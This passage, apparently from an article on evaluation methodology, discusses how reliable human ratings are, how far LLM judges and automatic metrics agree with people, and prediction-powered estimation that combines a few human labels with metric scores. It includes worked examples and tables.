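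Collecting more ratings per output makes human scores much more reliable. Graham and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 280 Spanish–English translations in two separate runs. The scores from the two runs correlated at 0.41 with one rating per translation, 0.76 with five, 0.91 with fifteen and 0.97 with forty. The ceiling matters less for model averages, which already contain little random error.

Automatic scores can correlate poorly with human scores even when the raters agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers by a small GPT-2 model to questions and writing requests. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967, which is unusually high. Two small LLM judges correlated with the average human scores at only 0.275 and 0.340, far below any plausible limit set by rater disagreement.

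A single correlation can also hide where a judge fails. In *Beyond correlation* (2024), Elangovan and colleagues divide outputs by how certain the human raters were. When raters split evenly between two answers, any judge, even one that chose at random, would seem as good as a person, because both would agree with a randomly chosen rater 50% of the time.

### When consistent raters measure something else

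A high ceiling shows that the raters are consistent, but they may be consistently judging the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found an example in ratings of 1,600 summaries from sixteen systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table shows the range over these four qualities for one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

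| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with the group's average | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Ceiling from rater noise | 0.85–0.98 | about 0.91 |
| Share of rating variance explained by the system | 18–34% | about 1% |

The crowdworkers' scores hardly depended on which system had written a summary, although the ceilings suggest that both sets of ratings are sound. One crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, but the source article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores, more than the system did. The experts' averages predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so a weak judge can't explain the gap.

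The two groups worked under different conditions, and Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap. In their second round, the experts could see each other's earlier scores, which violates Cumlin's assumption of independent errors and may have raised the experts' ceiling. Still, the last row is an easy check for anyone ranking models. If ratings hardly differ between models, even a very good metric can't be shown to rank them correctly.

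### LLM judges on closely matched systems

Using an LLM judge instead of BLEU doesn't remove the problem of comparing models of similar quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judges long, referenced answers to computer-science questions. Experts ranked answers from six systems, with ties allowed, and the team compared the experts' preferences with the benchmark's scores.

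| Systems compared | Benchmark and experts agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| The two best | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| The best and the worst | 83.7% | 73.1% |

The benchmark's agreement with people nearly doubles from the second row to the third, although the judge and its instructions are the same. A published agreement rate therefore means little without a list of the systems it was measured on.

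The judge might get the results in the third row without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose it always scored the better system higher, and each expert independently preferred that system 83.7% of the time. The judge would then agree with an expert 83.7% of the time, and two experts would agree with each other on 0.837² + 0.163² ≈ 73% of the questions. These figures almost exactly match the published ones, although the calculation ignores ties.

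One system also had a large effect on the correlation. The experts ranked Elicit, a research assistant, fifth, while the benchmark ranked it second. Hwang and colleagues had converted all the answers to one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read. They report a system-level tau of 0.40 with Elicit and 0.70 without it.

### Using a metric to save human labels

All the tests so far treat a metric as a substitute for human raters. In prediction-powered evaluation, people rate some of the answers and a metric's scores supplement their ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi use this method to estimate the difference in quality between two systems.

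Both models answer L + U instructions. People rate both answers to L of them, chosen at random, and the metric scores all the answers. For each instruction, let h be the first model's human score minus the second's, and m the same difference in metric scores. The estimate of the true human difference is:

estimate = λ × (average m on the U unrated instructions) + average of (h − λm) on the L rated instructions

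The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets. With λ = 0, only the human ratings count. The value that gives the most precise estimate is:

λ = covariance of h and m / ((1 + L/U) × variance of m)

Suppose people rate 100 instructions and leave 900 unrated. On the rated ones, the first model leads by 0.30 in human scores and by 0.08 in metric scores. On the unrated ones, its metric lead is only 0.05. With λ = 2, its estimated lead in human scores is 2 × 0.05 + (0.30 − 2 × 0.08) = 0.24. The 100 rated instructions seem to have favoured the first model slightly, so the method lowers its estimated lead from 0.30 to 0.24.

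For a fixed λ, a biased metric doesn't bias this estimate. If the metric overrates a model, its errors on the rated and unrated instructions cancel on average. BLEURT's inflated scores for GPT-3 therefore wouldn't be enough to rank it first, as long as people rated a random sample of its answers.

What matters is how closely m follows h from one instruction to the next. When there are many more unrated instructions than rated ones, the share of human labels that the metric saves is the square of their Pearson correlation. The prediction-powered saving ratio (PPSR) averages this over all pairs of models:

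PPSR = average over all pairs of models of r(h, m)²

If the correlation is 0.6 on every pair, its square is 0.36, which reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 36%. People could then rate about 161 instructions instead of 252 and get an equally precise estimate. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number by only 9%. Because the correlation is squared, −0.6 gives the same reduction as 0.6, so the ratio doesn't measure agreement with people.

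The reduction in variance also depends on the share of instructions that are unrated. It is exactly r² × U/(L + U), where r is the correlation, L is the number of rated instructions and U is the number of unrated ones. If people rated half of a set of 252 instructions, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the variance by 18%, compared with nearly 36% if unrated instructions far outnumbered rated ones.

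Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Combining GEMBA with human ratings brought this close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but MetricX, a learned translation metric, narrowed them much more.

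Their results support having people rate both systems on the same inputs. When each system had different inputs, the variance of the human-only estimate was 16% to 181% higher on average, depending on the dataset. They also warn that the standard test can find too many false differences when there are few ratings, and they offer a permutation test to use instead. Estimating λ from the same ratings can make the intervals too narrow.

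All of this evidence comes from machine translation, and BLEU and ROUGE may save far fewer human ratings on open instructions. In HREF, ROUGE's choices between two responses corresponded to a tau of about 0.2. If the score differences were jointly normal and centred on zero, that would mean a correlation of about 0.3 and a saving of about 10% of the ratings. This estimate is rough because HREF mixes many pairs of models. A reference-based metric also needs a reference for every unrated instruction, and if people have to write those references, that could take more work than the ratings it saves.
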